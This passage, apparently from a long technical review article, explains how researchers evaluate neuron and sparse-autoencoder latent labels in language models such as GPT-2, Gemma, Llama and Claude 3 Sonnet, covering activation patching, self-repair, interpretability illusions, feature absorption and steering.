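Here *xᵢ* is the token at position *i*, *pᵢ* is a weight that depends on the position, and *c*(*j*, *xᵢ*) is how much that token pushes neuron *j* up or down. One can calculate *c* for every token in the vocabulary, including tokens that never appear in the calibration text. On 1,000 web texts, the typical correlation between this approximation and the heads' real input was 0.95. The approximation was less accurate on the Bible, where common words such as "the" occur at an unusual rate.

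Neuron 704 seems to separate Commonwealth from American English. Tokens such as "favour", "centre", "London" and "BBC" raise its activation, while "favor", "center", "Texas" and "baseball" lower it. It had not fired on the calibration text, so its label can't come from a few striking examples in that text.

The list mixes spelling with subject matter, though. Since the neuron adds up contributions from the surrounding tokens, an article about London and the BBC should increase its activation even in American spelling. The label "Commonwealth English" may therefore be too narrow, or the wrong kind of label. A good test would compare the same article in both spellings, and then articles about Britain and the United States in each spelling. The weights also show only what makes this neuron fire. To learn whether the model uses it, one could remove the neuron and check whether GPT-2 becomes worse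 at choosing between "colour" and "color".

### Labels written by another model

Researchers selected these neurons individually, but automatically written labels for a whole model can give a broader picture. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills and other OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 then used each description to predict the neuron's activations on ten passages. The researchers scored each description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

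*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 neuron descriptions chosen at random from those that scored at least 0.8. Only about 0.6% of the neurons had descriptions that scored that high.

Their observational test has two parts. To find inputs that the neuron misses, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and write a sentence around each. On average, the neuron fired for 64% of them. To find inputs that the description misses, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activate the neuron and had the language model judge whether each one fitted the description. On average, 50% did.

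Huang and colleagues report that the neurons had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. They treat the description as a prediction of when the neuron will fire, so their terms are the reverse of those used for the dog and grass neurons. The neurons had a recall of 0.64 and a precision of 0.50 in the sense used for the dog and grass neurons.

A neuron described as responding to days of the week fired on "Wednesday" in "every Wednesday evening" but missed a "Thursday" at the start of a sentence. It also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it tended to miss days that did not follow "on". Another neuron, described as responding to small or minor changes, fired about as strongly on "drastic" and "major". A test that varied only the sentences around words for small changes would not have revealed this.

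A description can be this inaccurate and still score highly because the score is based on only ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose GPT-4 says a neuron responds to the years 2000 and 2001, when the neuron responds only to 2000. If one passage in 1,000 mentions 2001, there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages will mention it and reveal the mistake.

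Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. A stricter threshold would probably have raised precision, since weak activations often have little to do with a neuron's strongest response, but it would also have lowered recall. The errors on "drastic" and "Thursday" suggest that the threshold can't explain the whole problem.

### Swapping a neuron's activation between two texts

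Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons carry the concepts that GPT-4 attributed to them. They used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Quirke and colleagues used patching to hold later layers fixed, while Huang and colleagues swapped activations between runs on two different texts, a method they call an interchange intervention.

Suppose a model reliably completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001 and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a certain neuron carries the year, one can test it like this:

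1. Run the model on the sentence with 2000 and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run the model on the sentence with 2023.
3. During this run, replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one and leave everything else alone.
4. See whether the model now answers 2001.

If the model still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't determine the answer to this question, but it may matter for another task, such as deciding which of two years came first. Huang and colleagues therefore tried two tasks for each concept, using only examples that GPT-2 XL could answer correctly. For places, they asked for a country's capital, and for verbs, they tested the past tense. Each task had 256 pairs of texts. The score was the share of pairs in which the model switched to the answer expected for the other text.

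They tested groups of neurons as well as single ones, choosing them by how well GPT-4's descriptions had scored, at random, or by how much more strongly they responded to the concept's words than to other words. On most tasks, neurons chosen by description score did no better than random ones. Neurons described as responding to numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by their responses did far better than those chosen by description score or at random.

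The success of this last group is some evidence that language models tend to use the neurons that respond to a concept. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that responded most selectively accounted for 80% of the effect of patching all of them. Part of this is unavoidable, because patching a neuron that is inactive on both texts has no effect, and a random group contains many such neurons. Even so, the results suggest that GPT-4's descriptions are a worse guide to a neuron's role than direct measurements of its activation.

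Huang and colleagues found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the answer as expected, and so no evidence that the labelled neurons carry their concepts causally. But the test is demanding because it counts only complete changes of answer. A neuron that lowers the probability of "2024" from 80% to 70% influences the model but scores zero. The German neuron, which raised the loss by 10%, might also fail such a test. Measuring how much the probabilities shift would be more informative.

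The concept may also be spread over several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that each responded to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from the other token combinations observed. Patching one of the three would change only part of that sum.

### When later layers compensate

A small effect also calls for caution because the rest of the model can react to an intervention. In image networks, two units may already do the same job, so removing either has no effect. In a language model, a later part may also start doing more when an earlier part is removed. This can happen because later layers read the running total, which the removal changes.

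For example, suppose part A adds 4 to the score of the correct next word. Part B then adds half of whatever is needed to reach 6. Normally, B adds 1 and the final score is 5. If we remove A, B adds 3 and the final score is 3. The score falls by only 2, although A contributed 4.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) reports this kind of compensation in a language model. When the researchers removed one attention layer, another layer made up for part of the loss. They also found that late layers of neurons tend to lower the score of the most likely word. If an ablation makes that word less likely, these layers may lower its score less, which hides some of the damage. The model was trained without dropout, so it had not learned to compensate from training with missing parts.

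Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads in models of several families and sizes. They found that compensation was common but usually incomplete. It varied a lot from one text to another and sometimes overcorrected. Some of it came from a small set of neurons that stopped suppressing the right answer, and some came from simple arithmetic in the model's final step.

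Before producing its output, the model rescales the running total to a roughly standard size. Suppose the total has a component of 3 towards the correct word and 4 in an unrelated direction at right angles. Its length is 5, so rescaling it to length 1 gives the correct word a score of 0.6. If we remove a part that contributed 2 of the 3, the components are 1 and 4, the length falls to 4.12, and the correct word scores 0.24. It would have scored 0.20 if the total were still divided by 5. The rescaling therefore recovers about a tenth of the loss, even though no other part of the model has responded to the removal.

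These experiments removed attention layers and heads, which are much larger than one neuron. But neurons add to the same running total, so later layers could also compensate for a missing neuron. This might partly explain why removing one neuron from the largest model Gurnee and colleagues tested had so little effect.

Researchers can prevent compensation by freezing the later layers, as Quirke and colleagues did to measure the direct effect. The direct effect would be misleading on its own, because freezing also stops the later layers from responding to the neuron. For the selected German sequences, the increase in loss came through the later layers, so measuring only the direct effect would have missed the neuron's role there. A small total effect is best interpreted alongside both the direct and indirect effects.

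### When patching awakens an unused pathway

Patching can also err the other way, making a model seem to use something it normally ignores. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe how this can happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* Their warning is mainly about patching a direction instead of a single neuron, and the problem is easiest to see with two neurons.

Suppose neuron *c* has an activation of 1 for French and 0 for English, but an outgoing weight of zero. It detects French perfectly, but the model never uses it. Neuron *d* is always 0 on ordinary text and has an outgoing weight of 1, so the model's output equals *d*, which is 0 for both languages.

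The diagonal direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2 combines the two neurons equally. The French text has activations (1, 0), which gives a reading of 1/√2 along *v*. The English text has activations (0, 0) and a reading of 0. To patch the French reading into the English run, we add 1/√2 times *v*, which is (0.5, 0.5).

| Patched from French into English | *c* | *d* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
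| Neuron *c* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron *d* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both neurons | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Direction *v* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The reading along *v* differs between the languages only because of *c*. Patching it changes the output only because the patch switches on a dormant pathway through *d*. A researcher who found *v* by searching for directions that change the output might conclude that the model uses *v* to represent French, although the model does nothing with the difference between the languages.

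Makelov and colleagues found real examples in two tasks: recalling facts, and working out which of two named people had received something. They also gave an example in which patching a direction seemed to work properly, in a place where earlier research had already traced the model's computation. They therefore object to treating a changed output as sufficient evidence, not to patching directions in general.

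In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Zhengxuan Wu, one of Huang's co-authors, and other researchers argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since explanations that most people would find reasonable can also meet it. In their view, the examples found in real models came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. The two groups disagree about what to call the problem more than about the arithmetic, which shows that a patch can create a combination of activations that no ordinary text produces.

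The same problem can occur in a different form with single neurons, because each neuron is also a direction. This may be surprising, since a patched neuron receives an activation that it really has on another text, and every other neuron in its layer keeps its own. In the table, for example, patching *c* or *d* correctly changes nothing.

Suppose neuron *a* is 1 for French and 0 for English, neuron *b* is the reverse, and the output is *a* + *b*. The output is always 1, so it doesn't depend on the language. If we copy *a*'s French activation into the English run, both neurons equal 1 and the output becomes 2. Each activation is normal on its own, but the combination never occurs in either language.

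It is debatable whether this is an illusion. Neuron *a* does push the output up, and *b* normally cancels the difference. A researcher could correctly conclude that *a* affects the output, but would be wrong to conclude that the output depends on whether the text is French. Patching both neurons together shows this, because the output goes back to 1. So when patching one neuron changes the output, patching its whole layer too is a useful check. If the effect then disappears, it probably came from a mismatch between the swapped neuron's value and those of its neighbours.

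## Do sparse autoencoders find units that are both clear in meaning and used?

Single neurons may be the wrong units to study. If a model stores concepts as directions across many neurons, a method that finds those directions might produce units with one meaning each. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best-known attempt to do this.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. For each token, their SAE rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few dictionary items, as follows:

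1. It takes the model's activations at one point in the network as a list of numbers, *x*.
2. The encoder computes an activation for each latent *i*: *fᵢ* = max(0, *wᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*), where *wᵢ* is a list of weights and *bᵢ* is a constant. Most of these activations are zero, so the list of them is called a sparse code.
3. The decoder rebuilds the original activations by adding up one direction *dᵢ* for each latent that fired: *x̂* = *b* + Σ *fᵢdᵢ*.

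Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ*‖*dᵢ*‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activation, which encourages the SAE to use few latents for each token, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Multiplying by the length of *dᵢ* prevents the SAE from reducing the penalty by using tiny activations and very long directions.

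An SAE might undo superposition because it usually has far more latents than there are numbers in *x*. In the small network that stored five features as a pentagon in two dimensions, neither dimension picks out a single feature. But an SAE with five latents could point one encoder direction at each corner and set every constant to −0.31. When one feature is present at strength 1, its own latent has an activation of 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. The two neighbouring latents get 0.31 − 0.31 = 0, and the other two get negative sums, which also become zero, so each latent fires for exactly one feature.

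This fails if features often occur together. If two features whose directions lie on either side of a third feature's direction are both present, their sum points in the third feature's direction. The latent for the third feature then fires although that feature is absent, and the latents for the two features that are present do not.

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired on each token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variation in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest SAE, 65% of the latents never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

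The latents looked clearer in meaning than neurons. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, described 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, then used the descriptions to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the latents. The researchers also read examples for 50 of each and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts. In a random sample of latents from the smallest SAE, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer, so the SAE had not simply reproduced the neurons. But good descriptions are weak evidence about what a model has learned, since SAEs trained on models with random weights often get similar scores.

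### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

One latent in the largest SAE fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues estimated its precision, which they call specificity, by having Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text fitted the label for about 1,000 of the latent's activations. A rating of 0 meant the concept was irrelevant to the whole passage, 1 meant the connection was vague or distant, 2 meant it was loose, and 3 meant the label cleanly identified the text that activated the latent.

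Claude 3 Opus judged the texts that activated the latent strongly to be highly consistent with the label. Texts that activated it weakly included ones about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. The latent may fire weakly for related ideas, the label may be slightly wrong, or the SAE may have separated the concepts imperfectly. The researchers had chosen this latent because it seemed easy to interpret, so its precision is weak evidence of how precise a typical latent is.

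The latent fires on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. It also fires strongly on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, with the highest average activation of any latent in each sentence. The researchers had removed any English in brackets, so the response does not depend on particular English words. But every sentence names the bridge, so the test doesn't show whether the latent would respond to a description that leaves the name out.

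Templeton and colleagues varied the context more carefully for another latent, which responds to errors in code. It fired on "rihgt", a misspelling of the variable "right", in Python, C and Scheme. It did not fire on the same misspelling in ordinary English directions, so it isn't a general typo detector. It also fired on code that divided by zero, so it isn't limited to typos in code.

To test the bridge latent's influence, the researchers fixed its activation at ten times its normal maximum. Claude then described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they raised the code-error latent to three times its maximum on a correct program, the model invented an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on a faulty program, the model predicted the output the program would have produced without the bug.

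Templeton and colleagues call this kind of result compelling evidence that their labels match how the model uses the latents. The experiments did test a prediction, because the labels came from texts that activate the latents and the researchers often intervened on texts that don't. But they set the bridge latent to ten times its maximum activation, which never occurs naturally, so the result doesn't show how much Claude relies on the latent when someone mentions the bridge.

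Setting latents to zero where they normally fire gives better evidence of ordinary use. The researchers gave the model the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and compared the scores for "sad" and "happy" as the next word. They then set each active latent to zero in turn. Of the two with the largest effects, one responded to a wish to be alone and the other to sadness. Most of the latents with the highest average activation were less relevant to the answer, including one for the word "alone" and one for "be" in phrases such as "want to be".

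### Latents that stay silent when they should fire

Templeton and colleagues had more trouble measuring recall. They note that it is hard to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way, and that a latent may represent something narrower than its label. They call the test with Wikipedia sentences only a basic check. The SAE's dictionary is also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but they found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE.

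Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured recall without relying on labels. For each latent, they collected 15 short passages that activated it and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new passages with the same property, without giving it a description of the latent. A latent's score is the share of the new passages that activate it.

They sampled 10,000 latents from an SAE with about a million, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. After filtering, 2,061 remained, and most scored well. Of the 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 (2%) on at most a fifth. Ten passages per latent is a small sample, but chance can't explain these numbers. If every latent had a true recall of 87% and the passages were independent, only about seven of the 1,347 would fire on half or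 fewer, not 82.

A latent might also fail to activate because GPT-4.1-mini had misinterpreted the examples. To check this, annotators compared 102 passages with texts that had activated a given latent, without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the originals, versus 83% of 24 passages that had activated it. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated. One of the researchers helped annotate, but the blinding makes bias less likely. The passages therefore seem to have been fair tests, at least for latents that are easy to describe.

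The filtering makes it harder to generalise from these results. Tian and colleagues kept only latents that fired often enough to supply 15 examples from 2 million tokens. They also required that at least 90% of the examples still activate the latent when cut down to about 20 tokens. These rules excluded 79% of the latents in the largest SAEs, so the results describe mostly common and simple ones. The study also counts a latent as firing on a new passage if its activation is above zero, even at a hundredth of its usual strength.

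Larger dictionaries had lower recall, averaging 92 to 94% for SAEs with 65,000 latents and 85 to 87% for those with a million. The decline appeared across seven types of SAE, and in the largest SAEs it remained after Tian and colleagues accounted for how often the latents fire. A larger dictionary can give rarer concepts their own latents, but each latent then seems to detect its concept less reliably.

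Recall looks much worse when the test passages are based on a label, because the label may be wrong. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent with the standard label "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A passage about an HTML template, written to fit this label, didn't activate the latent, but a passage about the Dart programming language activated it more strongly than any text in the original sample. Someone testing the standard label would have concluded that the latent was faulty because it missed most code, when it was probably never a general code latent.

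### How a specific latent absorbs a general one

Some latents fail to fire on examples of their apparent concept because a more specific latent fires instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this with latents that respond to a word's first letter, a concept that is easy to check. One latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B appeared to detect words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most of these words but not on "short", where a latent that responds to variants of "short" fired instead.

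The penalty on activation encourages this. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" as two directions of length 1 at right angles. An SAE with a separate latent for each must activate both on "short", so the penalty is 2λ. It could instead give the "short" latent a decoder direction that is the sum of the two, with length √2, and leave the "starts with S" latent inactive on that word. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The "starts with S" latent still fires on "snake" and "spoon", so it looks like a good detector with an arbitrary exception.

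Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one feature, present in 5% of inputs, occur only with another, present in 25%. The latent for the more common feature no longer fired when the rarer one was present. Its precision would still be 100%, but its recall would be 20/25, or 80%.

They also tested whether the "short" latent carries the information about the letter in Gemma. They asked the model for the word's first letter and removed latents one at a time. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. The "short" latent has only a small component along the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly the same amount. When they removed that component first, removing the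 rest of the latent no longer had a significant effect.

So a researcher who removed the "starts with S" latent and then asked Gemma for the first letter of "short" would see no change. They might conclude that Gemma doesn't use the concept, when it was using the concept through a different latent.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Adjusting how many latents fire at once changes the errors but doesn't eliminate them. The first-letter latents tend to have high precision and low recall when few latents fire, and low precision and high recall when many do. No SAE matched a simple classifier trained to predict the first letter directly from the model's activations. That classifier had the advantage of labelled examples, but its success shows that the activations contain the first-letter information.

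### Latents that track inputs and latents that change outputs

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, examined whether the latents that respond clearly to a word are also the ones that make a model produce it. They began by passing each latent's decoder direction straight to the model's final step, as if no layers came in between. This gives the 20 tokens that the latent would promote most directly. They then calculated two scores:

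- The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the latent most strongly that are also among those 20.
- The output score measures what happens when the latent is switched on strongly after the neutral prompt "In my experience,". It takes whichever of the 20 tokens the model then ranks highest and multiplies its probability, *p*, by 1 − *r*/*V*, where *r* is the token's rank and *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The same quantity without the intervention is then subtracted.

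Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 random latents in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores but near-zero output scores. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few latents scored highly on both.

For example, a latent in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is close to zero. Moderate steering with it had no clear effect. Strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. With the right amount of steering, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

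These scores don't show that latents with a clear meaning are rarely used. The input score measures whether a latent fires on the same words that it promotes, so a latent that fired only on "Dallas" and promoted "Texas" would score 0, even with perfect precision and recall for Dallas. In a model that predicts the next word, late latents should promote words other than the ones they fire on. A latent with a low output score may still be used, because later layers may turn its activation into something else, as happened when the "primary" latent led to "school". The German neuron in Pythia also had much of its effect through later neurons.

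The output score is still useful for choosing latents to steer with. Without selection, the steered texts contained on average 0.5 to 0.6 of the promoted tokens. Using only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while removing latents at random made no significant difference. Arad and colleagues also used AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs had previously performed poorly. The table shows results for two layers of Gemma 2 9B, where higher is better.

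| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench's creators reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, in Arad and colleagues' own test without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, a method that retrains a small set of added weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, which is true relative to earlier reported results. Compared with their own test without selection, the gain was 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31, so some of the improvement must have come from other differences in how they steered the model. Asking the model for the concept still worked about twice as well as the best SAE result.

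*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several tasks and steering methods, the latents whose activations correlated most strongly with a behaviour were not the best set for producing it. Other latents pointing in a similar direction could be about as effective, even with lower correlations.

### Are the most active latents the clearest?

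An SAE may have thousands of latents with clear meanings that rarely contribute anything. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) therefore weighted latents by how much they contribute to the SAE's code. They defined a latent's dominance on an input as its activation divided by the sum of all latents' activations, and averaged this over many inputs. They then compared the most dominant quarter of latents with the rest across more than 600 SAEs.

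In the test of how clear a latent is, a language model first described the latent from its strongest examples. A language model then saw the description and three new texts, which activated the latent weakly, moderately and strongly, and had to rank them by activation. Guessing would give the exact order one time in six. The model succeeded 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest.

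The difference is small but statistically clear, and it appeared in 65% of the SAEs. It also varied with the type of SAE. The types differ mainly in how they keep the code sparse. TopK, for example, keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents and sets the others to zero.

| Type of SAE | Correct rankings, most dominant quarter | Difference from the rest, in points |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | −5.9 |
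| TopK | 59.2% | −5.1 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | −4.0 |
| P-anneal | 67.1% | −3.2 |
| Standard | 60.5% | −1.1 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | +1.1 |
| Gated | 60.8% | +1.7 |

The differences for the last two types were not statistically significant. Zhang and Wang suspect that their settings let too many latents fire at once in these SAEs. In tests on artificial data, where they controlled the number of latents firing at once more closely, JumpReLU showed the largest deficit. The table therefore does not reliably show which type of SAE is best.

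The deficit remained when Zhang and Wang compared latents with similar firing rates, so it probably isn't fully explained by dominant latents firing more often. The result also depends on how well a language model writes and uses descriptions. Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found a similar problem with image SAEs in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*. A score based on the similarity of a latent's activating images changed considerably with the network used to judge similarity.

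Zhang and Wang describe dominant latents as those "contributing most to model computation", but dominance doesn't measure this contribution. A latent could account for a large share of the SAE's code without later layers using it, just as the latent for the word "alone" fired strongly but had less effect on the model's answer. The finding is a good reason to check the dominant latents before relying on an SAE, but it isn't evidence that the latents a model uses most are unclear in meaning.

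They did test the effects of one pair of latents directly. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired together on only 7 of 366 occasions, but their decoder directions were similar. When the researchers added each direction to the model on 18 prompts where neither latent was active, both usually raised the score of the same next word. The two latents seem to share one output direction but fire in different contexts. Each alone would fail a test of invariance to the surrounding grammar, although the pair might pass.

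### Are neurons good enough after all?

SAEs would be worth these complications if neurons were much worse units for explaining what a model does. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, which are small sets of units that account for a particular behaviour.

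The behaviour was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". Some sentences included a distracting noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each type of sentence, Arora and colleagues did the following:

1. They estimated how much each unit affected the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms, using 300 pairs of sentences.
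2. They kept the units with the largest estimated effects, fixed all the others at their average activation, and measured how much of the difference remained on 40 new pairs. They call this faithfulness.
3. They did the reverse, fixing only the chosen units at their averages. They call the share that remained completeness, and here a low value is better.

Suppose the right verb form normally leads by 4 points, and by 0 when every unit is fixed at its average. If the chosen units alone produce a lead of 3.8, faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95. If fixing only those units at their averages leaves a lead of 0.2, completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05. The chosen units are then nearly sufficient and nearly necessary for the behaviour.

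About 200 of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. The researchers needed about the same number of SAE latents.

Earlier studies had found neurons far worse. One reason, according to Arora and colleagues, is that those studies mostly examined each layer's output, which mixes the neurons' activations together before they are added to the model's running total. Like BERT's sentence coordinates, the coordinates of that output have no activation function, so they are less likely to be meaningful. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

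The rest of the gap came from how researchers estimated each unit's effect. The usual method changes an activation in small steps and adds up the estimated effects, which can be inaccurate in deep networks. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which estimates effects in a simplified version of the model with linear steps in place of nonlinear ones. They used the simplified version only to choose neurons, then tested them in the original model. Neurons also avoid a problem with SAEs, which reconstruct the model's activations imperfectly and leave an error that no latent explains.

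These circuits show that the model uses a small set of neurons, but not that each neuron has a clear meaning. To study meaning, Arora and colleagues asked a chat version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons. They sorted 23 of these, chosen for their especially meaningful descriptions, into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's answer in the way the label suggested. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

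One neuron had the description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Across 50 similar questions, Arora and colleagues varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value. In most cases, they could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital. This is stronger evidence of ordinary use than Claude's response to the bridge latent, because the changes were much closer to normal activations. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, failed to change an answer by patching a single neuron. However, the two studies used different models, and Arora and colleagues selected the neurons with the largest estimated effects before looking at their descriptions.

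The other 234 neurons in the Dallas circuit may be much harder to interpret, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are still too large for a person to understand easily. A neuron can also have a clear role in one task and still be polysemantic. Templeton and colleagues found that random neurons were less interpretable than random latents across all kinds of text, which is compatible with small, effective neuron circuits for a single task. Testing whether the 200 neurons that control verb agreement have clear meanings would require text unrelated to verb agreement.
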